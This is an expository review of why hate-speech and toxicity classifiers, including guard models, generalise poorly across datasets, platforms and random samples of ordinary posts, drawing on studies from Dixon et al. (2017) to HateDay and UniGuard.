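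In the best-known experiment on shortcuts, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw trained a toxicity model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Their 2017 paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reports that the model gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. The test set, drawn from the same source, was 9.6% toxic. If the training set had about the same share of toxic comments, nearly 60% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic. The word "feminist" was no more frequent in toxic comments than in the rest.

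Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless texts containing the most affected terms, enough to make each term's ratio of toxic to non-toxic text match that of the whole dataset. Toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length, so the team balanced the ratio separately for texts of different lengths. The new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts instead. All the models had the same network design, and the team trained each version ten times.

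To test the models, the team put identity terms into templates such as "I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything" and made 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They compared the false positive rate for each term t with the rate for all the examples together, and added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The total was 74.13 for the original model, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the model with balanced data. AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. All three models used the same network, and the control received as much new text as the balanced model, so the improvement must have come from the content of the added texts, which amounted to less than 4% of the original dataset.

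However, about 70% of the original gap remained. The method also works only for listed words, and the team chose its 51 identity terms by hand. Short templates are also a narrow test, because they show that the model relied on the terms but not how often it would wrongly flag real comments by gay users.

Dixon's team corrected the ratio of toxic to harmless text for each term. A classifier may also do worse on a group that appears too rarely in the training data, whatever the ratio. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, 2023) measured both imbalances in Jigsaw comments. For two of the three models tested, both correlated with larger gaps in error rates between groups, and to almost the same degree. With only gender, race and religion to compare, the correlations were not statistically significant and cannot show which imbalance matters more.

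Classifiers newer than the networks of 2017 still learn identity shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on about 269,000 examples from Civil Comments. Its average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy was only 59.0% on the worst of sixteen test groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of eight identities.

Ravuru and Srivastava also checked which patterns the classifier was using. They had one language model propose surface patterns and used statistical tests to keep those that correlated with a label. Another language model then rewrote comments to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. All ten patterns they tested on Civil Comments passed this test, and six of them contained identity terms. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the effect of any single pattern may be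 smaller than it appears.

The check matters because a model does not always use a correlation in its training data as a shortcut. In a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern had ten times the usual odds of appearing with a particular label, yet neither of the two models tested relied on it. Word counts like Dixon's show which words a model might rely on, but an experiment on the model is needed to confirm that it does.

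Removing a shortcut can make a classifier flag fewer harmless comments but miss more toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions of one correction method on BERT. One used the nine of their patterns that also passed a stricter test, and the other used a list made up entirely of insults. For all eight identities, the version with their patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic comments.

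Recent general-purpose language models can also judge a sentence differently when only the group named in it changes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changed only the group's name in hateful HateCheck templates. The verdict changed for 10.5% of the templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. In these cases, the model flagged an attack on one group but missed the same attack on another. The test shows that the name caused the change, but it can't link this behaviour to any particular training data.

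### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new text. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution in use the target, T. For any classifier h from a class H of possible classifiers:

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the error on text like the training data. The second, ½d, measures how much the source and target text differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source posts and how often they disagree on target posts. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. When developers estimate d from samples, the bound gains a further term that shrinks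 as the samples grow.

The proof uses h*, the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½d, and their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

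With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 20% and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 28%, but it could be 6%. A high upper bound therefore does not prove that the classifier fails. The two platforms may differ mainly in ways unrelated to harm, such as how much people talk about football, and these differences raise d without necessarily causing any errors.

Ben-David and colleagues illustrated this with Amazon reviews, training a classifier on reviews of one type of product and testing it on reviews of clothing. To estimate the distance between two types, they trained a simple classifier to tell their reviews apart. With books or DVDs as the source, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed more errors than random guessing would make. They did not intend the bound to predict error rates, but training on more distant products did lead to more errors. A moderation team could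 estimate the distance between its training data and a new platform's posts in the same way, before labelling any of them.

λ is different, because a high λ does establish failure. By definition, no classifier in H has a total error below λ, so one that does well on the source must do badly on the target. The image policies make this concrete. The most permissive policy labels every image safe, and the strictest labels 59% of the same images unsafe. Every classifier that sees only the image must get each disputed one wrong under one policy or the other, so λ is at least 59%. A classifier with 5% error under the permissive policy will have at least 54% under the strict one.

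More data from the source can't fix a difference in labelling policy. A million more images labelled under the source's permissive policy would only repeat the same judgement. Labels from the target would help, and so would more information in the input. Llama Guard, for example, receives the policy along with the conversation. The same message under two policies then becomes two different inputs, so one classifier can in principle get both right.

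The size of λ also depends on what the classifiers in H can distinguish. In the invented example, classifiers that look only for the group's name must treat all posts containing it alike. If they flag all of these posts, the error is 20% on the training posts and 98% on the other platform, a total of 118%. If they flag none, the errors are 80% and 2%, so λ for these posts is the lower total, 82%. For classifiers that read the whole sentence, λ might be close to zero. More varied examples could then help them find a better rule, but wouldn't help the name-only classifiers, because no better rule is available to them.

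The distance d is zero in this example, because all posts with the name look alike to a classifier that checks only for the name. The two platforms seem identical, yet the model fails almost completely. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a similar case on a number line. Source points, all labelled 0, alternate with target points, all labelled 1, and each classifier can divide the line at only one place. The two sets are so finely interleaved that the distance between them is tiny, and no point changes its label. Yet the best classifier for the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

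They also prove that, without labelled target data, neither a small distance nor a small λ alone is enough to guarantee success, even when every text has the same label on both platforms. A popular remedy gives extra weight to the training posts that most resemble the new platform's. The same paper shows that this can greatly reduce errors on one task and greatly increase them on another, even though the training data for the two tasks look the same.

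Labelling target data avoids this uncertainty, and with enough labels the old data may become unnecessary. In an example from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, based roughly on the Amazon reviews, the error bound is lowest without the source data once there are 3,130 labelled target examples, however large the source dataset is. That number depends on the simple classifier and the distance they assumed, so it can't be used to decide how many posts a moderation team should label.

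## Transfer between datasets and platforms

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one labelled dataset, then test it on held-out text from that dataset and on a dataset that someone else collected or labelled differently. The gap between the two scores is the usual measure of how well the classifier transfers.

The gap is hard to interpret because two datasets rarely differ in only one way. Suppose a model trained on news comments from 2017 does badly on tweets from 2021. The platform has changed, but so have the topics, the slang, the collectors' search keywords and the annotators' guidelines. If the comment annotators marked only attacks on protected groups and the tweet annotators marked every insult, a model that learned the narrower rule perfectly would still miss many of the tweets marked as insults.

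### Large falls without leaving Twitter

In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) kept the platform constant by using four datasets of English tweets. Three are known by their creators' names (Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, and Founta), and the fourth is OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset. The team reduced every labelling scheme to abusive or not abusive, trained a BERT model on each dataset and tested each model on all four. The table gives macro F1 in per cent.

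| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | 88 | 53 | 58 | 60 |
| Davidson | 69 | 94 | 92 | 68 |
| Founta | 60 | 76 | 93 | 74 |
| OLID | 63 | 73 | 92 | 77 |

Readers usually compare these results along a row. The Waseem and Hovy model scores 88 on its own test set and 53 on Davidson's, a fall of 35 points, while the Davidson model loses only 2 points on Founta's. Yin and Zubiaga report falls of 2 to 30 points, which leaves out the worst cases.

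The OLID model scores much higher on Founta's tweets than on its own, presumably because Founta's are easier to classify. Reading down a column allows for this, since it compares different models on the same tweets. On Founta's tweets, the models trained on OLID and Davidson come within 2 points of the model trained on Founta's own data. On each of the three datasets other than its own, the Waseem and Hovy model scores 18 to 41 points below the model trained on that dataset.

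Topic overlap explains some of this pattern. Founta's dataset contains about 6,600 tweets that match the search terms behind OLID, so the two have a lot in common. Waseem and Hovy shared their data as a list of tweet IDs, and by the time Swamy and colleagues downloaded the tweets, only 17 of the 1,972 racist ones were still available, which left the dataset almost entirely about sexism. By contrast, sexist terms from a standard lexicon matched only 55 of OLID's 14,100 tweets. A model trained on OLID marked 57% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data as inoffensive. The model may have seen too little sexism to recognise it, or OLID's annotators may not have counted such remarks as offensive, and the test can't separate these explanations.

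### A dataset dominated by two users

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that the Waseem and Hovy data was also narrow in authorship. In their copy of 14,949 tweets, two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote 96% of the racist tweets. A program that only recognised these two accounts would reach an F1 of 87%.

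Two neural models, then the state of the art, had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. Mistakes in method inflated both scores. One team had let its model learn word representations from both the training and test tweets. The other had included each hateful tweet three times before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. With these mistakes corrected, macro F1 was 73% and 80%. Arango and colleagues then divided the data so that no user appeared in both sets. Macro F1 fell to 44% and 35%, and the models detected 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets.

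The models also did badly on a separate Twitter dataset about immigrants and women, from the SemEval 2019 competition, with a macro F1 of about 47%. To fix this, Arango's team limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. The new training set had half as many tweets, but the F1 for hateful tweets on SemEval rose from about 21% to 53% for one model and 62% for the other.

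The improvement is smaller than it looks. The retrained models wrongly flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets, up from less than 7%. Since 42% of the SemEval tweets are hateful, flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 59%. The split by user is strong evidence that a few prolific authors had inflated the scores. The evidence that limiting their tweets restores transfer is weak, especially because the retraining also added a second dataset.

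### How collectors choose posts

Classifiers sometimes transfer well between platforms. Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2019 experiment by Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer in which three datasets, drawn from Wikipedia, Twitter and partly Usenet, transferred well to one another, with F1 scores above 70. Models trained or tested on other datasets scored around 60 or less. Wiegand's team attributed the good transfer to less biased sampling and a higher share of explicit abuse among the harmful posts. Two of the three datasets had the smallest proportions of abusive posts in the study, which contradicts Swamy's conclusion that datasets with more abuse transfer better.

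Hong and Gauch (2023) included the same three datasets in a larger comparison using BERT, in *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge*. They balanced harmful and harmless posts in each dataset, so the proportion of harmful posts can't explain the differences. A model trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 of 0.83 on Founta's tweets, and a model trained on Founta's tweets had 0.80 on the Wikipedia comments. But the Founta model scored only 0.54 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, even though both datasets come from Twitter. Dataset size doesn't explain the pattern either, because the best average transfer came from the smallest dataset, which had only 964 messages.

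The model trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets had the largest drop, from 0.90 on its own dataset to an average of 0.56 on other platforms. A model trained on Reddit posts had the second-largest drop, from 0.93 to 0.62. However, its harmful and harmless training posts came from two different datasets, so it may have partly learned to tell those datasets apart. That would have raised its score on its own data without improving its scores on other platforms.

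Keyword searches are a common cause of biased sampling because they miss hateful posts that contain no known hate words. To avoid this, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, started with a large random sample of tweets. They trained several kinds of model on five existing datasets, kept every tweet that at least one model rated as likely hateful, and paid people to label a random selection of them. The finished dataset has 9,667 tweets from 9,534 users, and only seven users contributed more than two. The accuracy of existing detectors dropped sharply on this dataset.

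Some of that drop may come from a broader definition of hate. Rahman and colleagues' examples of hate without hate words include a joke about Republicans controlling all three branches of government and still getting nothing done. The definition behind HateCheck requires hate speech to target a protected group, so it excludes mockery of a political party. A detector trained on that definition would be right to let the joke through, but Rahman and colleagues' benchmark would count this as an error.

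### Detectors in 2026

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of existing detectors on four benchmarks before training their own on synthetic data. HateBenchSet contains text that language models wrote about 34 identity groups. HateXplain has posts from Twitter and Gab, and Measuring Hate Speech has comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The fourth is Davidson's Twitter dataset, without the tweets that annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful. The table shows the F1 for hateful text, in per cent, for some of the detectors.

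| Detector | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify (BERT version) | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.4 | 83.6 | 77.8 | 62.1 |
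| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 |

Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, scores 29 points lower on its worst benchmark than on its best. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is nearly 40 points. Detoxify has the lowest average in the table, yet it beats every other detector except Llama 3.1 70B on Measuring Hate Speech. An operator who chose a detector by its score on one benchmark could easily pick one that does badly on another.

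Gaps of similar size also occur within a single benchmark. On HateBenchSet, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92.8% for text about Christians and 63.5% for text about straight people. The three human-written benchmarks all date from 2021 or earlier, so these results are poor evidence of how the detectors would perform on newer platforms.

### Disagreement about what counts as hate

In this test, the general-purpose language models in the table were given only an instruction, with no hate-speech dataset to learn from, so the quirks of one narrow training set can't easily explain why Gemini's score falls so far on Measuring Hate Speech. That benchmark's definition of hate is a more likely reason. Its annotators rated each comment on ten attributes, such as respect and insult, and its creators combined the ratings into a continuous score. Someone then has to decide how high a score counts as hate.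 If the cut-off includes comments that are very rude but not hateful, a model that distinguishes rudeness from hate will miss them, while Detoxify, which learned to detect toxicity in general, will often catch them.

Zhang and colleagues also put Llama Guard 3 at a disadvantage by treating only its "hate" category as a positive answer. If it flagged a threat against a minority under a different category, that would count as a miss.

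New-Wave Hate, a benchmark of newer topics, shows the problem of definitions more clearly. It covers hostility towards Asian people, hostility over the Russia-Ukraine war, ageism, and abuse connected with masks, vaccines and the 2021 Capitol riot. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 82% on the anti-Asian posts and 72% on those about the war, but between 27% and 41% on the other four topics. All six commercial systems did best on the same two topics.

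Zhang's team treats the low scores as failures to detect emerging hate. But the paper defines hate speech as an attack on people for inherent characteristics, and wearing a mask or joining a riot isn't one. A system that applied this definition strictly would score low on posts attacking people for those things. Age is more debatable, and some of the errors are probably real failures. Even so, the pattern is consistent with the systems and the benchmark differing on which groups count.

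Human annotators also disagreed when Zhang and colleagues asked three of them to label each of 400 texts from their synthetic dataset. The average agreement between pairs was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three annotators agreed on 281 texts, and a jury of six AI systems matched their label on 98% of those. On the other 119, the jury matched the majority label only about 60% of the time. Much of the error on this data was therefore on texts that the annotators disagreed about.

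None of these experiments measures how much of the gap between benchmarks comes from labels and how much from text. Researchers could find out by having the same annotators relabel a sample from every benchmark under one definition, then testing the detectors again. Any gaps that disappeared would have come from the labels.

### Training on several datasets at once

Combining several datasets is an obvious remedy when one is too narrow. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) merged 13 hate-speech datasets, keeping only English tweets and removing near-duplicates. They trained four language models on the full mixture and on individual datasets. Because the mixture was far larger than any single dataset, they also trained each model on a sample of the mixture the same size as the single dataset that had worked best for that model. The table shows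 macro F1 averaged over twelve test sets.

| Model | Best single dataset | Mixed sample of the same size | Full mixture (58,213 tweets) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTweet | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| TimeLMs | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| BERT | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |

Mixing sources raised the average by 3 to 10 points without adding any tweets. For BERTweet, with a sample of 5,290 tweets, mixing brought most of the benefit, and using eleven times as much data added only 1.5 points. For the other models, with samples of 1,146 or 2,098 tweets, the extra data helped more than mixing did.

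The comparison gave the mixture two advantages. The mixed samples had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, which the single datasets did not. More importantly, the twelve test sets came from the same datasets as the mixture, so a model trained on the mixture was trained on tweets from every test source. The results show that one model can work on many known sources, but not that it will work on a new one.

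Only one test set came from outside the mixture. All four models scored 10 to 25 points higher on it when trained on the small mixed sample than when trained on the best single dataset. They also did better with the small sample than with the full mixture. But the test set has only 171 tweets, all labelled by a single annotator, and only 20 are hateful, so one more or fewer detected changes recall by five points.

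In Zhang's audit, Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector that Antypas and Camacho-Collados released, had the highest F1 of any detector on Davidson's tweets, at 90.8%. Its training mixture includes Davidson's dataset, so this is close to a within-dataset score and is weak evidence of transfer. The mixture also includes HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech.

### Footballers and politicians

In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this confusion by collecting and labelling all the data themselves. They gathered 28,000 tweets addressed to British members of parliament and to footballers in England's top leagues, with equal numbers for men and women in each occupation. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The platform, the language and the four labels stayed the same, while the topic and the person addressed changed. However, crowdworkers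 labelled the tweets to footballers, while a trained group labelled the tweets to politicians and agreed with one another more often.

Macro F1 fell more when models were tested on tweets to people of a different occupation than on tweets to people of a different gender. Models trained on tweets to footballers scored 0.65 on footballers and 0.58 on politicians, while models trained on tweets to politicians scored 0.68 on politicians and 0.56 on footballers. Models trained on tweets to men did as well on tweets to women (0.72 on both), and models trained on tweets to women lost only about 3 points on men. Differences in the mix of labels may account for some of the drop between occupations. In the random samples, most tweets to footballers were positive and fewer than 4% were abusive, whereas about half of those to politicians were critical and 12 to 13% were abusive.

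Williams and colleagues also varied the mix of groups in the training data while keeping its size at 3,000 tweets. Models trained on only one of the four groups had a macro F1 of 0.61 to 0.68 on the complete test set. Training on a mixture of all four gave 0.70, and an even split between male footballers and male politicians gave 0.71. Using all 12,000 training tweets, four times as many, raised the score only to 0.73.

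Macro F1 here averages four labels, however, and a moderator cares most about one of them. The paper's published counts of correct and incorrect predictions make it possible to work out the F1 for abuse alone:

| Training data | F1 for abusive tweets |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 tweets to female footballers | 0.56 |
| 3,000 tweets to male footballers | 0.58 |
| 3,000 tweets to female politicians | 0.59 |
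| 3,000 tweets to male politicians | 0.62 |
| 3,000 tweets, all four groups | 0.61 |
| 12,000 tweets, all four groups | 0.66 |

For abuse, training on the small mixture worked no better than training on tweets to male politicians alone. This is partly because 84% of the abusive tweets in the test set were addressed to politicians, which favours a model trained on such tweets. The mixture beat each of the other three groups alone, and a developer can't know in advance which group will be best. But variety helps less for abuse than the headline figures suggest.

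When the team took a model trained on one group and trained it further on another, 125 labelled tweets from the new group were usually enough for a clear improvement, and most of the gains came within the first 500. The model generally kept its performance on the original group. Across twelve pairs of groups, vocabulary overlap had a correlation of 0.7 with how well a model transferred. Measuring this overlap needs no labels, so a moderation team could check it before paying for any.

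### Between social posts, chatbots and agents

Guard models learn from conversations with chatbots, so Zhang's audit of Llama Guard 3 is also a test of transfer to social media. Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, the general-purpose model that Llama Guard 3 is built on. The guard model was 10 points better on HateXplain and 2 points better on Davidson's tweets, but 5 points worse on Measuring Hate Speech. Training for chatbot safety seems to help with some social media posts but not all, or perhaps only under some definitions of hate.

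Researchers have studied toxicity in chatbot conversations as a separate problem at least since ToxicChat, a 2023 dataset of real exchanges between users and AI. The dataset is now standard material for guard models. *UniGuard* reports that the smallest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 74.7% on ToxicChat and between 66% and 86% on seven other tests of prompts and replies.

Those scores fall sharply when the input is a record of an AI agent's actions. On ATBench, a benchmark of such records, the same Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 9.8%, a version several times larger has 8.3%, and Llama Guard 3 has 7.3%. AgentDoG, a guard model made for agent records, reaches 71.1%. Specialised training does not necessarily transfer to other tasks. PolicyGuard, made to detect violations of written policies, has an F1 of 87.6% on that task but only 7.1% on ATBench.

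*UniGuard* aims to improve transfer by varying the format of the training data. It uses a language model to rewrite 1,000 cases from existing safety datasets as longer conversations and as records of one or several agents at work. Ordinary fine-tuning on this material raised the small Qwen3Guard model's score on ATBench from 9.8% to 46.7%. Adding a training objective that rewards the model for representing all versions of a case in a similar way raised the score to 66.0%. The finished model lost only 0.35 points on average on the original tests of prompts and replies. The paper does not claim that the model can handle new kinds of harm or unfamiliar tools, and the agent records used in training are synthetic and may be simpler than real ones.

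## Curated datasets against a platform's ordinary posts

Cross-dataset tests compare one curated dataset with another, and researchers usually build both by looking for posts that are likely to be hateful. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), whose dataset appears in several of the tests above, describe a typical method in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They took a lexicon of hateful words and phrases, found 33,458 Twitter users who had used them, and paid crowdworkers to label about 25,000 of those users' tweets that contained a term from the lexicon. Only 5% of the tweets were judged hateful by most of the annotators who labelled them. Other researchers aim for a near-even split, as in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), where 48% of the tweets are hateful.

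Ordinary posts on a large platform resemble neither dataset. The direct way to measure a classifier's performance on them is to label a random sample and run the classifier on it. Few teams do this because hateful posts are so rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a team has to label about 14,000 posts to find 100 hateful ones.

### A random day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, ran this test on a large scale. They took all 375 million tweets from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022 and removed the retweets. They then randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label became the final one. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets.

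On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets, which insult or swear without attacking a group, outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. The broad definition of hate included attacks on people for their politics, such as "Greens are vermin", and these attacks made up 66% of the hateful tweets in German.

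Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, up to five popular open models for each language or country, and two small general-purpose language models. These detectors' mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on a sample from the existing academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

The 9.4% figure includes some very weak detectors that an operator would not choose. The table shows the best detector on each HateDay sample, with its average precision in per cent and a 95% confidence interval for the HateDay figure.

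| Sample | Best detector | Academic datasets | HateDay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | Perspective | 18.7 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| English | Perspective | 52.9 | 10.1 ± 3.5 |
| French | Perspective | 40.1 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| German | open model | 64.3 | 19.3 ± 5.0 |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5 | 11.1 ± 5.9 |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 30.9 | 14.5 ± 6.9 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
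| Turkish | Perspective | 31.4 | 6.5 ± 3.8 |
| United States | Perspective | 52.9 | 12.3 ± 3.4 |
| India | Perspective | 61.9 | 42.9 ± 5.8 |
| Nigeria | open model | 65.7 | 30.9 ± 1.3 |
| Kenya | Perspective | 31.6 | 9.1 ± 6.1 |

These detectors average about 20% on HateDay and 47% on the academic datasets. (The paper also gives Perspective's score on the English academic datasets as 58.9%, but using that figure would barely change the average.) The drop ranges from 2 points in French to 54 in Indonesian. Even the best detectors could not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any sample.

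### What rarity explains

Average precision falls as hate becomes rarer, and hateful posts make up about 31% of English academic datasets but only 0.7% of HateDay. Some of the drop from 40% to 9.4% would therefore occur even with ideal training data, so the drop is weak evidence about training data.

An earlier study, *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), varied the training data but kept the test sample fixed, so the two effects can be separated. The researchers labelled a random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful, and trained the same language model, XLM-T, on four datasets. The scores are average precision in per cent.

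| Training data | Held-out part of the same dataset | Random Nigerian tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HateXplain: US English posts from Twitter and Gab | 84.2 | 0.6 |
| HERDPhobia: Nigerian tweets, hate against Fulani herdsmen only | 62.0 | 3.3 |
| HSCodeMix: Nigerian tweets about a protest movement and an election | 70.5 | 1.9 |
| NaijaHate: Nigerian tweets, many target groups | 79.0 | 22.5 |

Every score in the right-hand column comes from the same network tested on the same tweets, so the difference between 0.6% and 22.5% must come from the training data. The bottom row shows how the rarity of hate lowers the score. Even with well-matched training data, the model dropped from 79.0% on a held-out set that was more than a quarter hateful to 22.5% on the random sample. The greater variety of hate in the random sample may also explain some of that drop.

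The model trained on HateXplain gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "How are you", because one word in the greeting is spelt like an antisemitic slur in American English.

The comparison favours NaijaHate because its training and test labels followed the same guidelines, so some of its advantage may come from a shared definition of hate. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing two parts of the NaijaHate training data. The team found the first part, 1,607 tweets, by searching for 89 hate-related words and 45 names of communities. It found the second part, another 2,405 tweets, by active learning, in which a model helps choose the next examples to label. The team trained a model on the first part, ran it on 100 million tweets, labelled 100 of the tweets in the top tenth of scores, added them to the training data, and repeated this 25 times.

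When the team cut both parts to the same size and the same mix of labels, models trained on the active-learning tweets consistently did better on the random sample. The active-learning tweets were more varied. Among the hateful ones, 72.5% contained none of the search terms, compared with 7.5% in the keyword-based part. In the random sample, 93.8% of the hateful tweets contained none, so a search for those 134 terms would have missed about 46 of the 49.

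Forty-nine is a small number, so the exact scores would change with another sample, but a gap between 0.6% and 22.5% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap is better evidence that narrow data does harm than anything in HateDay, although it comes from only one country.

### The groups that datasets leave out

To study the effect of narrow data, Tonneau and colleagues checked in HateDay whether academic datasets cover the groups that people actually attack. In two-thirds of the samples, political hate was much more common in HateDay than in the academic datasets. Hate based on gender was often more common too, and hate based on religion less so.

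For each language or country, HateDay calculates the share of academic datasets that covered each kind of target and the share of its own hateful tweets aimed at that target. It compares the two sets of shares using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly and 0 when the sets have no targets in common. For example, if half the datasets covered religion and the other half gender, while half the hateful tweets were about gender and the other half politics, the similarity would be 0.5.

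Detection was better where the match was closer, with a correlation of 0.76 (p = 0.003). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance (r = −0.47, p = 0.127). English had 590,142 labelled posts and French had 18,071, yet average precision on HateDay was 10% in English and 38% in French.

With only twelve points, both correlations are imprecise. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.93 for the match between targets, and from −0.82 to 0.14 for the amount of data. A strong benefit from more data is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible. The points also overlap, since the English and US samples share the same academic datasets. Each sample contained between 31 and 430 hateful tweets, all from one platform on one day.

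A more serious problem is that the detectors may not have been trained on the academic datasets. The training data for Perspective, the best detector in ten of the twelve samples, is not public, so the target groups in academic datasets are at best a stand-in for the groups in that data.

The prevalence of hateful tweets is a rival explanation. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and applied Twitter's own policy on hate. From its figures, the correlation between the share of tweets that were hateful and the best detector's average precision is about 0.5. It rises to about 0.77 without Turkish, which Perspective does not support. Dropping a point after seeing the data is poor practice, but the change shows that twelve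 points are too few to settle much.

The hateful tweets that the detectors missed are more informative, because they allow comparisons within a single sample. Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if its score was not in the top 1%. Political targets were overrepresented among the misses in ten of the twelve samples, and religious targets were underrepresented in ten. This is what one would expect if the detectors had been trained on plenty of religious hate and little political hate. However, the team used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which may not count political parties as identities. In that case, the detector's definition of hate differed from the annotators', and more training examples of political hate would help only if their labels followed the annotators' definition.

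### Why India did better than the United States

Perspective had an average precision of 42.9% on Indian tweets and 12.3% on American ones, even though most English hate-speech datasets come from the United States.

Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to how closely the targets of hate in the datasets match those in ordinary posts. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample, and four of the five Indian datasets they surveyed covered religion. In the United States, political hate was among the most common kinds, but American datasets contain little of it.

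Two results count against this explanation. The best open model made for Indian text scored only 7.8% on the Indian tweets, no better than the best open model on the American ones. If the Indian datasets matched Indian hate so well, models built for India should have benefited most. The gap between the countries also persisted when the 2026 study applied Twitter's policy, which does not list political groups as protected. The best average precision was then 28% for India and 7% for the United States. Because political hate does not count under that policy, missing examples of it cannot explain the remaining gap.

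Prevalence probably explains part of it, since 0.56% of the Indian tweets were hateful under Twitter's policy, compared with 0.17% of the American ones. Perspective's training data may also have contained many attacks on Muslims, but no one outside Jigsaw can check.

### Newer models on random samples

HateDay's detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and its test of general-purpose language models was weak. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This allows only four scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets well. The models were also small, with 8 billion parameters each, and the prompt did not define hate.

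The 2026 study tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, and gave it a definition, but the model still achieved high recall only with very low precision. Achieving both is hard when only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, the average across languages under Twitter's policy. To catch 80% of them with 50% precision, a model can wrongly flag no more than about one in 430 harmless tweets.

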